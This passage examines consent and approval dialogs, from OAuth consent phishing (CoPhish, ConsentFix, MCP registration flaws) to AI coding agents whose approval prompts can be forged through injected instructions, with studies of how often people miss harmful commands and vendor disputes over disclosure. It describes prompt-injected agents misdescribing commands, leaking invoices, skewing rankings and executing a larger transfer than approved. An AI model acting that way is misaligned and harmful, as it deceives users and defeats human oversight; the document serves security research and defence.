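Google must also review an app's request for certain sensitive permissions before users can grant them, according to its *Sensitive scope verification*. The developer has to request the narrowest access the app needs, justify it in detail and supply a video demonstration. "Restricted" permissions, which give wide access to a user's data, go through a further review. An app that handles such data through its own server also needs an independent security assessment every year, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*.

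A reviewer can ask why an app for opening documents needs to send email, which a user who just wants to open the document is much less likely to do. Some apps are exempt from the review, including those for personal use and those still in development.

Google's controls reduced the number of apps with this kind of access. ADTmag's *Google Publishes App OAuth Verification Guidance* (2019) reports that the number fell drastically after Google reviewed outside developers' access to its users' data in 2018. Many of the excluded apps may have been harmless, so the drop doesn't measure how many attacks the controls prevented.

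### Administrator approval and limits on users

Google and Microsoft have taken many decisions away from ordinary users within organisations. From 8 July 2019, new users of Google's business service could not install an unverified app unless an administrator had marked it as trusted (Google, 2019). Trusting an app also gave it access to data types the administrator had otherwise restricted, so one mistaken approval could undo several earlier restrictions.

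Microsoft blocks users from approving apps that it considers risky and sends the request to an administrator. It has also made its default rules stricter in three steps:

- From July 2025, users could no longer let outside apps read their organisation's files and sites, according to Microsoft (2025).
- From late October 2025, Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) extended the restriction to mail and to Teams chats and meetings, with an exemption for some email programs.
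- From June 2026, Microsoft (2026) added further permissions for contacts and tasks. Topedia's list of restricted permissions now has 36 entries.

These defaults don't apply to organisations with their own rules, and they don't cancel permissions that users have already granted, so a malicious app that someone approved in 2024 could keep working. Microsoft thinks users who are disappointed by an app are very unlikely to remove its access.

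The evidence that these limits have reduced attacks is encouraging but indirect. In *ConsentFix*, written for the security company Push Security, Jennings (2025) says stricter defaults have made it increasingly difficult to connect malicious outside apps to Microsoft business accounts. Wiz found 19 malicious apps in a campaign from early 2025, before the first of the three changes. But consent phishing continued after those changes, and Paubox reports that during 2026 it went from custom work by capable attackers to something criminals could rent.

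### CoPhish and the permissions that remained

*CoPhish* is a demonstration that consent phishing can still work under the newer rules. It uses Copilot Studio, a Microsoft service with which customers build their own chatbots, or "agents". Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) describes what the user would experience:

1. The user receives a link to a chatbot at a genuine Microsoft address, on a page that resembles Microsoft's own Copilot.
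2. The "Login" button leads to the permission page for the attacker's app.
3. The user accepts, copies a numeric code into the chat as Microsoft's normal process requires, and can then talk to the chatbot.
4. In the background, the chatbot forwards the user's token to the attacker. It does so from Microsoft's servers, so the user's own network traffic contains no sign of it.

CoPhish manipulates users into approving a malicious app on a real permission page. The attacker builds a chatbot that makes the request look trustworthy and collects the resulting token. The attack doesn't depend on prompt injection or on fooling a language model.

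Datadog Security Labs found that ordinary users and certain administrators were still at risk. An attacker who already controlled one account in an organisation could register an internal app and ask that user's colleagues for access to their email, chats, calendars and OneNote notebooks. Datadog expected Microsoft's October 2025 change to leave only the notebooks exposed to this attack. The administrators were at risk because, unlike ordinary users, they could approve any permission for any app. Sending decisions to administrators therefore reduces the number of people who can make a mistake, but each mistake can do far more damage.

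Microsoft described CoPhish as social engineering but promised to work on a fix, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*. Datadog recommends that organisations set stricter rules than Microsoft's defaults and stop ordinary users from registering apps.

### ConsentFix and other ways to get a token

ConsentFix tricks victims into handing over an authorisation code. Despite its name, it doesn't rely on a misleading permission page. Push Security detected it in a campaign that targeted several of its customers. The victim opened a legitimate but hacked website from Google's search results and saw what looked like a routine check that they were human. The page asked them to sign in to Microsoft and then paste a web address back into it. That address contained the code, which the attacker could exchange for a token.

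The sign-in was for Azure CLI, Microsoft's own command-line tool for managing its cloud services. Microsoft trusts this tool by default, so the limits on outside apps don't apply to it. A victim who was already logged in only had to select their account, and may not have realised they were authorising anything.

NVISO's *ConsentFix (a.k.a. AuthCodeFix)* (2026) uses the more accurate name "authorisation code phishing" for the method. Connect2id describes it as an OAuth process that the attacker starts and finishes, while the victim only logs in. The process did not check that the person logging in was the person who started it. Jennings advises organisations to look for Azure CLI logins by employees who have no reason to use the tool, since most legitimate users are administrators or developers.

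Kali365, a phishing kit that the FBI warned about on 21 May 2026, also captures tokens without a malicious app. Hive Security says the kit uses device code phishing, which abuses a login method meant for devices that are awkward to type on. Hive Security distinguishes this technique from classic consent phishing.

In the Salesloft-Drift incident of 2025, customers had approved a legitimate connection between business services. Attackers later compromised that connection and used its tokens to reach more than 700 organisations' Salesforce accounts, according to The Hacker News (2026). A better permission page would not have helped, because it was reasonable for customers to approve the connection at the time.

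### Open registration for MCP clients

AI agents have brought back a problem that Google began to address in 2017. When a user connects an agent to an online service through MCP, the agent's software (the MCP client) often requests access through OAuth. There are too many clients for every service to register each one by hand, so many services let clients register automatically.

A developer must give Google a company name, a web domain and contact details to register an app. The automatic process that hi120ki describes lets anyone submit a name and a logo without proving who they are. If the service disables a malicious client, the attacker can immediately register another.

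Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 servers that connect MCP clients to online services through OAuth. They found three weaknesses that bear directly on the user's decision:

- 114 servers let an anonymous client choose any web address to receive the authorisation code.
- 72 did not show users where the code would go.
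- 12 accepted a client identity that nobody had registered, so the permission page could show misleading details about who was asking.

Every server tested had at least one of the nine flaws the researchers looked for. They tested only servers with automatic registration and had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls, so better-protected servers may be missing from the sample. They also did not take over real users' accounts, so the results show opportunities for attack rather than actual theft.

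Showing users where the authorization code will be sent would give them something to check. Most legitimate MCP clients receive the code on the user's own computer, according to hi120ki, so an unfamiliar website would be suspicious. Cloudflare tells developers who use its OAuth software to show the client's name, the permissions and the destination on a page that other sites can't forge or embed.

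Some MCP servers had a different fault that let an attacker bypass the victim's permission page. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes a case at the payments company Square, whose login system treated every client behind the MCP server as the same app. Once a merchant had approved one client, the system reused that approval for the next without showing the permission page.

The MCP server had its own permission page for each client, but an attacker could approve that page themselves and send the merchant the link to the next step. If the merchant clicked, the attacker's client gained access to the account, including its transaction history and bank details. The merchant saw no permission page, so the attack bypassed consent rather than manipulating it. Zenity Labs' attack on ChatGPT's agent builder similarly relied on connections that the user had already approved.

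The server should have checked that the approval and the final login came from the same browser. Obsidian Security recommends this check and advises servers to accept only trusted destinations for the code. Square's first fix restricted destinations for new clients but left existing clients vulnerable. Obsidian reported this and similar flaws in July and August 2025, and the companies fixed them in late September. Model Context Protocol guidance now requires servers of this kind to record which clients each user has approved and check that record before contacting the other service.

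A newer registration method requires each client to publish its details at a web address. Services can then block or trust particular domains, and an attacker at least needs to control a domain. The method doesn't prevent consent phishing, and only 3 of 78 services offered it when Obsidian Security checked.

### How far the comparison with agent dialogs holds

Consent phishing and Lies-in-the-Loop attacks both depend on the attacker giving the user a reason for a request before the user judges it. Users pressed a genuine button in both cases, after reading a reason for the permission page in the 2017 email or a reason for Claude Code's command in Checkmarx's fake security report.

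An agent's approval dialog is weaker than an OAuth consent screen in how it describes what the user is approving. An OAuth provider has a limited list of permissions, so it can write a fixed sentence for each one. Nobody can do this for every possible shell command, so some products rely on the model's own description of the command, which an attacker can falsify by injecting instructions.

Descriptions from software outside the model may not be enough to protect an agent's users. Consent phishing succeeds even though the provider writes the permissions. The users who approved the fake Google Docs app were wrong about who was asking for access and why.

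Still, accurate text could be more useful in an agent's dialog than on an OAuth permission page. Many honest apps ask for access to contacts, so users can't identify an attack from that request alone. A coding agent's dialog usually concerns a single action, so users can more easily notice a file or server unrelated to their request.

Publisher verification has no close equivalent for most agent dialogs. The user's own agent, a genuine product from a known company, makes the request. The attacker may be an unknown person who wrote a line in a README or a product review, and no registration process would have checked them. Verification could help with external tools and MCP clients, which have identifiable developers.

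Administrator approval works best when requests are rare. A company can wait several days before adopting a new app, but a coding agent may ask for approval dozens of times in one session. For agents, it is more practical to block certain actions in advance, as Microsoft's default limits do for app permissions and Claude Code's optional ban on edits outside the working folders does for files. However, a rule strict enough to stop attackers can also stop software that people rely on, such as the email programs that Microsoft exempted.

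OAuth providers may also still be able to limit the damage after a user approves a malicious app. Google could cut off the fake Google Docs app for every user at once because Google had to accept the app's token each time the app used it. But an agent's developer can't retrieve a password file once a shell command has sent it to an outside server. The user has to find out that the passwords were stolen and then change them.

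## How often people notice a harmful request

Even an accurate approval dialog protects users only if they read it and refuse harmful actions. Most of the research on how often they do this dates from 2026, and most of it tests harmful actions that the dialog describes accurately. There is much less evidence on how often people notice that a dialog is forged.

### A game with 409,000 decisions

The largest dataset comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. Players' mean accuracy was 66.3%, which Wauters equates with missing one threat in three. The miss rate depended heavily on the type of threat.

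| Type of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out, or running outside code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

About 7% of players approved every command. Another 35.2% caught every threat, but some of them did so by refusing nearly every command. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

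Players missed `npm run analyze` more often than any other threat, approving it 64.7% of the time. This command runs a script stored in the project's settings. Unlike Antigravity's dialog in Straiker's test, the game showed the script's contents, including an upload to an outside server, in the agent's history just above the question. Players missed the game's three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code.

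The game is a poor guide to how often people miss threats at work. Players chose to take part, knew that threats were coming, and saw a threat in about 34% of commands, which probably made them more alert than usual. They were also in a hurry, because each run lasted 60 seconds, according to the game's launch thread, *Continue?* (Wirbelwind, 2026). That works out at about six seconds per command. Some people may have played several times and learned the answers.

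Players also disagreed about which commands were dangerous. The game counted reading a shell's settings file as a threat, but it's harmless for a developer who keeps no passwords there. One player complained that the game treated stopping a program as safe only because the agent had said so. The comparison between types of threat is more useful than the overall score, since players judged all the types under the same conditions.

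### How rare attacks change the task

Suppose a developer answers 100 approval dialogs a day for 230 working days, or 23,000 a year. That seems plausible for a heavy user who approves commands by hand. Anthropic speaks of "dozens or hundreds" of such decisions a day and has found that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week in the tool. Suppose also that five of the year's dialogs are attacks, and that the developer misses one attack in three and refuses 3% of harmless requests. The number of attacks is invented, because nobody has published a reliable rate.

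On average, the developer would stop about 3.3 attacks and approve 1.7, with about an 87% chance of approving at least one. A better reviewer who missed only one attack in twenty would still have a 23% chance of approving at least one during the year, and one may be enough to lose a password file. These percentages assume that the outcome of each attack is independent of the others, but five attacks that used the same trick might all fool the same person or all fail.

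The developer would also refuse about 690 harmless requests at work, so only about one refusal in 200 would stop an attack. With the game's mix of commands, the same developer, with the same skill, would be right in more than nine refusals out of ten. At work, about nine weeks and 4,600 harmless dialogs would pass between attacks.

### Why acceptance rates are hard to interpret

Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval dialogs, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97% and suggested that many users were approving requests by reflex.

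Users may be careless, but the acceptance rate can't show whether they are. When nearly all requests are harmless, careful and careless users have almost the same acceptance rate. In the example above, a reviewer who refused all five attacks and nothing else would accept 99.98% of requests, while someone who never read a dialog would accept 100%.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than single commands. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and a single command, such as one to run the tests, gives them much less to disagree with.

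*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and does not necessarily mean that people trust the agent more. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of dialogs, and only three said they read the dialogs carefully.

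Acceptance rates also leave out dialogs that users have switched off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files. Weak user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. Of those 105, 80 involved actions that were approved automatically and 31 involved dialogs that didn't give the user enough information; some involved both.

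Some users who switch off approval dialogs still supervise the agent. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

### Harmful actions that the dialog shows truthfully

The largest controlled test comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval dialog with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. At that rate, the developer in the example would approve more than four of the year's five attacks.

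Anthropic published this result to support its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because a bad command in the test environment could not damage their own projects. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the command was plainly visible and most people approved it.

Yan found more resistance among people outside the software industry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, and the dialogs described all of them in plain language. The 34 participants who decided on actions one at a time approved 40.3% of the seven. They approved a public post about the user's travels 20.6% of the time, and a call to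 the airport to confirm a flight 88.2% of the time.

Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since a traveller may welcome a call they didn't request. Yan's figures therefore measure how often people let an agent exceed its task, which isn't quite the same as how often they miss an attack. People in another group could set rules in advance to allow or block whole types of action, but they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that brought up a dialog. The two groups are hard to compare because the group with rules saw only the actions it hadn't already allowed or blocked, and Yan recruited some of its members after random assignment had ended.

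Other studies asked people to supervise longer stretches of work, where the problem was usually an error and not an attack:

- In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected results, but often not in a way that would expose a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely.
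- *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in lists and summaries of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.
- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 participants supervise browser agents in four different ways. With methods based on a plan, the agents took fewer problematic actions, but people did not become equally better at stopping such actions once they could see them.
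- In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent's written plan beside the web page it was using. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

The last result suggests that when a browser agent asks for confirmation, showing the user both the page and the agent's explanation doesn't guarantee that the user compares them, because a user can't watch the page while reading the explanation.

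### Habituation and approval fatigue

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. Psychologists call this habituation, and security researchers studied it long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of this history. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accepted consent dialogs with little thought if they resembled familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few users noticed or understood the permissions an app requested during installation. Akhawe and Felt showed in 2013 that the effect of a security warning depended strongly on its design.

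Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more dialogs. Repetition is the likely cause, though testers who got through 50 dialogs may also have been quicker to click from the start. Wauters found that miss rates also rose towards the end of the game, when players were running out of time.

If attention is limited, asking users for approval more often can make them less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who gets tired, and warns that an attacker could exploit this fatigue by flooding the reviewer with requests. For example, an attacker who controls an agent could have it request approval for dozens of harmless commands before the harmful one.

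One remedy for approval fatigue is to ask users only when their answer matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code showed 84% fewer dialogs when it ran commands in a sandbox without asking. An automatic check that raises too many false alarms would bring the fatigue back.

### Harmful actions in disguise

Hossain and colleagues come closest to testing a misleading approval dialog. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, and it then asks the user to approve sending the report to the auditor. The request gives the correct file and recipient, but a short dialog leaves out that the report contains the full invoices, which makes this a representation mismatch.

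The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the dialog, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones. Volunteers could recognize about a third of the harmful requests from the action alone, but for the rest they had to connect the action with earlier steps.

| What the dialog showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
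|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information clearly helped. Volunteers also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, but that explains only a small part of the improvement. The last version's advantage over the full log is less certain: 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. Neither version helped much when the harm depended on several linked steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each version.

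At 33.2 seconds each, a developer who saw 100 of the longer dialogs a day would spend 55 minutes on them, about twice as long as on the short version. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, so the volunteers had far more reason to keep reading than a developer would.

However, nobody in that study read a false description. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested active deception. Its 303 participants completed everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, the agent inflated a travel company's price to make a competitor look better.

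Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of people who had seen a single general notice about risks at the start answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside each reply and 25.0% of those who got an alert that interrupted the task. Li and colleagues report that just 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The paper gives two sets of group sizes, so the comparison between warnings is less reliable than the general finding that few people noticed. The figures also measure what people reported later, not whether they approved a particular action.

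There is therefore fairly good evidence that many people approve harmful actions that are in plain view. There is no reliable figure for how often they do so when the dialog is forged, and Checkmarx published too little about its informal test to provide one. None of the studies above compared people who saw a harmful command with an accurate description to people who saw the same command with a false one.

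A good disguise should make a harmful action harder to notice, so people probably miss disguised actions at least as often as they miss harmful actions in truthful dialogs. A clumsy disguise could make the action easier to notice if the padding or encoded text looked suspicious. Disguises matter most for users who pay attention. In Anthropic's test, 86.4% of people approved a plainly dangerous command, so a forged description could have fooled at most the other 13.6%.

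Sabri's pilot study *Stop Pressing 1*, from the hacker conference DEF CON 34, tests disguised actions more directly. In high school computer science classes, students review an agent's requests, some of which have misleading summaries, hidden changes to arguments or substituted actions. In one group of dialogs, students predict what an action will do before they approve it. Sabri counts how often students catch the bad requests and how often they wrongly flag good ones, but the published abstract gives no results.

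## Whether a misleading dialog counts as a vulnerability

When a user approves a harmful action that the dialog misdescribed, vendors and researchers disagree about whether the user failed to check the action or the product failed to show it. A vendor that accepts a report as a vulnerability usually fixes the flaw and publishes an advisory, often with a CVE identifier, a number in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Security teams use these identifiers to find programs that need updating. If the vendor closes the report as "informative", as Anthropic did with both of Checkmarx's, users may never hear about the problem.

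### The vendors' case

Checkmarx's first report to Anthropic, on 27 August 2025, concerned a file whose name contained a command. When Claude Code ran a routine check on the file, the name became part of the shell command and opened the calculator. Anthropic replied that Claude Code had asked for confirmation first, so the user could have refused. It invited Checkmarx to write again if it found a way to run code without a confirmation prompt.

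Checkmarx instead sent the padded dialog, in which the dangerous part was off the screen. Anthropic gave the same answer, that "Users are responsible for carefully reviewing all permission prompts", and added that this included scrolling up to see the entire prompt.

Anthropic's test is whether the user approved the action. This is easy to apply, and Checkmarx called the company's explanations consistent and clear even though it disagreed with the result. Some test of this kind is necessary because developers need coding agents that can run dangerous commands, and a vendor can't be at fault every time a user approves one.

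Anthropic also pointed out in its reply to Wiz that users must confirm they trust a new folder before Claude Code starts work in it. If a user trusts a folder containing a malicious link and then approves an edit there, Anthropic considers the attack outside its threat model, the set of attacks it undertakes to defend against.

Anthropic made a similar argument about Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report on projects whose settings make an agent start an attacker's program as soon as the user trusts the folder. Anthropic treats trusting the folder as consent to the project's whole configuration. It considers it a vulnerability if a program starts before the user answers the trust prompt, and fixed one such case in 2025, but considers the product to be working as designed if the program starts afterwards. VentureBeat describes the same pattern in Anthropic's replies to other security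 researchers.

Microsoft told Checkmarx that the Copilot Chat behaviour required several non-default user actions, did not reproduce reliably across environments, and came with warnings. Microsoft also assumes that users review and trust the code they choose to run. It passed the report to its engineers to see if they could make the behaviour more transparent.

Microsoft's decision is easier to defend than Anthropic's because, in Checkmarx's demonstration, Copilot Chat displayed the command correctly until the user answered, so nobody approved a misdescribed action. The decision therefore doesn't show how Microsoft would treat a dialog that was false when the user read it.

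### The case for informed consent

Wiz argues, in response to Anthropic, that consent requires accurate information. If the dialog names a project setting but the edit changes the file that controls remote logins, a user who approves it hasn't agreed to change the login file. Wiz writes, "The consent is formally present but substantively empty." It doesn't claim to have the final answer, and calls the disagreement a question of design philosophy.

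Utevsky goes further, arguing that a dialog must describe the action accurately and give enough context to judge whether it is safe. The accuracy requirement is hard to dispute, but the context requirement is much less precise. Few existing dialogs would meet it, since even an experienced developer may need to read a whole program to know whether it is safe to run.

Checkmarx accepts that users bear some responsibility, but points out that they generally don't know about this kind of attack. People have been warned about suspicious emails for decades, but far less often about false text in their own tools.

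Adversa AI objects that Claude Code's trust prompt doesn't tell users what they are accepting, though it doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to decide where its security boundary lies. An older version of the prompt warned that project settings could start programs and let the user trust the folder with those programs turned off. Version 2.1 replaced this with a general question about trust and a statement that Claude Code could read, edit and execute files there. Google's Gemini CLI listed the programs by name, so a more informative prompt was possible.

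### What the vendors' decisions covered

The vendors reached different decisions about similar reports.

| Report | Decision | Reason given, or flaw described |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmarx on Claude Code | Informative | The user approved the command and should have read all of it |
| Checkmarx on Copilot Chat | Not a vulnerability | Unusual user actions, unreliable reproduction, existing warnings |
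| Wiz on Claude Code | Informative | The user trusted the folder and approved the edit |
| Wiz on Amazon Q | CVE-2026-12958, high severity; AWS released a fix on 27 May 2026 | A missing check on links that lead outside the workspace |
| Wiz on Cursor | CVE-2026-50549, critical severity; Cursor published it on 5 June 2026 | A write without approval when Cursor couldn't resolve the path |
| Wiz on Google Antigravity | Google deployed a fix on 22 May 2026 and was still considering a CVE in July | Wiz gives no reason |
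| Utevsky on Claude Code | Out of scope, though Anthropic later changed the dialog | An exclusion for symbolic links, and the user's trust in the folder |
| Utevsky on Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI | Declined | Users would be attacking themselves |
| Utevsky on Codex CLI | False positive | Theoretical, and the user approves the copy |
| Utevsky on Cursor's terminal agent | Duplicate | Another researcher had reported the underlying flaw |

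Wiz writes that most vendors treated its finding as a vulnerability. By 8 July, three of the six vendors had fixed it, one had rejected it, and two had acknowledged the report without releasing a fix.

The two CVEs also support the informed-consent argument less than they appear to, because Amazon Q changed the file before the user could answer and the official record for Cursor describes a write without approval. Both tools would fail Anthropic's test too. Anthropic published a CVE for a similar flaw in Claude Code, which followed a link out of the workspace and wrote there without asking, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026).

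Google's Antigravity fix is better evidence for Wiz's side, because the user in that attack saw and approved a dialog. But Google rejected Utevsky's report because the victim has to download a malicious project and approve a command, and Wiz's attack on Antigravity also required both. The difference may be that Utevsky used a shell command and Wiz used the agent's own file editor, though neither account includes an explanation from Google.

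An older advisory for Claude Code is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's position. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the prompt that asked users to trust a folder did not properly explain that "yes" would let Claude Code execute files there without further confirmation. The user saw and accepted the prompt, and the only fault was what it left out. The advisory has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and the fix was a clearer warning.

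That advisory appeared on 3 September 2025, six days after Checkmarx reported the forged dialog. Anthropic could argue that it wrote the trust prompt itself, whereas an attacker wrote the misleading text in Checkmarx's test. That argument doesn't apply to Wiz's report, where Claude Code's own question named the wrong file.

### When Anthropic added its link warning

Wiz reported the problem to Anthropic on 14 February 2026, and Anthropic rejected the report within a day. Wiz later found that versions from 2.1.173 onwards warned users about links, and asked Anthropic whether the report had prompted the change. Anthropic refused to comment.

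On 7 July, the day before Wiz published, Anthropic gave a different account. It said that it had added the warning in version 2.1.32, on 5 February, as hardening after an internal review, and that the refusal to comment had been an automatic reply. By this account, Anthropic did not reject Wiz's finding and then quietly adopt its advice.

The public record doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.32 don't mention a link warning, but release notes often leave things out, so this is weak evidence against the company's account. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), the advisory on links that bypassed Claude Code's blocked-file rules, gives that account some indirect support. It appeared on 6 February, so Anthropic was evidently working on links around that time.

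However, Wiz lists version 2.1.42, released on 13 February, as affected, so the warning may have covered only some files or situations. Anthropic's handling of links was incomplete until at least 5 March, when it fixed another case in which Claude Code, while accepting edits automatically, could create new files outside the working folder through a linked parent folder. Running Wiz's test project on versions 2.1.31, 2.1.32 and 2.1.42 would probably show who is right.

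Even if Anthropic's date is correct, the company had decided that users needed this warning before it told Wiz that the attack was outside its threat model. These positions are compatible, since companies often add protections they don't consider obligatory. But Anthropic didn't mention the warning in its quoted reply, though it would have been the obvious answer to Wiz's complaint. Whoever handled the report may not have known about the warning.

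### Where careful reading could have helped

The two arguments give different answers depending on what the user could have learned from the dialog.

In Checkmarx's calculator test, a user who scrolled up could have found the real command, so Anthropic's argument is somewhat convincing. The argument is weaker when harmless text surrounds the command. Expecting everyone to check so carefully is also unrealistic, given that most of Anthropic's own testers approved a dangerous command that was fully visible.

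The product can enforce this duty more reliably than users can remember it. Anthropic's October 2026 rule prevents users from approving recently blocked calls unless they can read them in full, a check the company told Checkmarx was the user's job. A padded dialog is at least a design flaw, and whether it is also a vulnerability depends on how much reading a vendor can reasonably demand.

In Wiz's test, Claude Code's question showed a file name that concealed the real destination, so reading every word of the question would not have helped. The user would have had to leave the dialog and inspect the file separately, with no sign that this was necessary.

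Trust in the folder doesn't fill this gap, because the link led outside it. Anthropic promises in its August 2026 documentation that in manual mode, where the user decides on each action, Claude Code can't write outside the starting folder and its subfolders without explicit permission. A user who approves a change to `project_settings.json` has given permission for a file inside the starting folder.

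The best reply for Anthropic is that a malicious project can do harm in many other ways once a user trusts it, for example through a test script that the user asks the agent to run. Showing the real path would not make such a project safe, but it would let the user refuse this edit, and in Wiz's tests some of the agents had already identified the real target. The informed-consent argument is much stronger when the product can easily find the relevant fact and leaves it out, and "vulnerability" is the right word in that case.

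The same reasoning applies to the disguised video copy in Utevsky's demonstration. The folder argument is stronger there because the overwritten settings file was inside the trusted project, but users may accept that a project can contain harmful code without accepting that a request to copy a video will change the agent's settings.

In Kumar's test, the administrator approved a correct request to transfer 20 units, and AgentOS then transferred 2,000. Reading the request more carefully couldn't have prevented this, and there was no malicious folder for the administrator to distrust. They could only have discovered the change afterwards, in the payment records.

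Both arguments lead to the same conclusion here, because nobody consented to the larger transfer. In 2025, Cursor treated a comparable flaw as a vulnerability. That flaw let an attacker replace the command behind an already approved settings entry.

### Rules and products since May 2026

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed the disclosure programme that had handled Checkmarx's report and directed researchers to a public bug bounty. In the bounty's rules, Anthropic announces a project to fix ways for commands to bypass Claude Code's permission dialog. Researchers may still report such bypasses, but Anthropic will probably close many of the reports as duplicates. The announcement covers commands that avoid the dialog, and leaves unclear whether a dialog with false contents also counts.

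Other parts of the rules could support either answer. Anthropic normally excludes social engineering, including phishing, from rewards, and it could count forged dialogs as social engineering. It also excludes clickjacking, in which a web page tricks someone into clicking a disguised button, but only on pages with no sensitive actions. A disguised button that did something sensitive might therefore qualify, even though the user did click it. A forged approval dialog is similar because the user does answer it, but the label is wrong.

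A report that leads Anthropic to describe a security risk in its documentation can earn $100. The exclusion for symbolic links that Anthropic cited to Utevsky isn't in the published rules and may come from earlier or separate terms.

By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation was more open about the limits of approval. It says the working-folder boundary "is a permission prompt", so a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. It recommends a sandbox for a firmer limit. On 6 November, Anthropic also added a setting that denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for a user's approval. Both changes reduce how much depends on the user's answer, but neither makes a misleading dialog a vulnerability under Anthropic's rules.

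Auto mode changes the question of responsibility because a classifier makes most of the decisions. When the security researcher Rehberger reported an attack that began with a request to summarise a web page, Anthropic couldn't answer, as it had answered Checkmarx and Wiz, that the user should have read the dialog. It replied that auto mode was working as designed, although it lists planted instructions among the threats that the classifier should block. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* gives Rehberger's paraphrase of the rest of the reply, which was that the classifier is a best-effort convenience and "not a security guarantee".

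## Dialogs written from the real action

Lies-in-the-Loop attacks work because the agent, which may be following an attacker's instructions, supplies much of the dialog. In the main proposed defence, a component outside the agent, called a trusted renderer, writes the dialog instead. The renderer intercepts the waiting action, works out what the action would do, and writes the dialog from that. It may also show the agent's narration, but only with a label warning that the text is untrusted.

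In the invented example of a command that runs tests and also sends out passwords, a trusted renderer would supply the missing file and server names. The attacker would still control the command, so the renderer has to analyse it instead of just copying it onto the screen.

### What you see is what you sign

Weng traces this defence to a rule for digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign", which requires the display to match the content that the signature covers. A person signs what they see on the screen, but the software calculates the signature from the underlying file, and the two can differ.

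*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a similar requirement in European payment rules from 2018. For remote payments, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes.

Hardware wallets put the display on a separate device. Ledger, which makes them, says a protected chip drives the screen directly, so malware on the computer can't alter the display. This helps only if the owner can understand what the screen shows.

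### What the Bybit signers could not read

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took roughly $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. At least three people had to approve any payment from the affected wallet, which they managed through the web application Safe Wallet.

The security firm Sygnia concluded that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's machine and changed the application's code, and a second firm, Verichains, agreed, according to DL News. Bybit says neither firm found signs of a compromise in Bybit's own systems.

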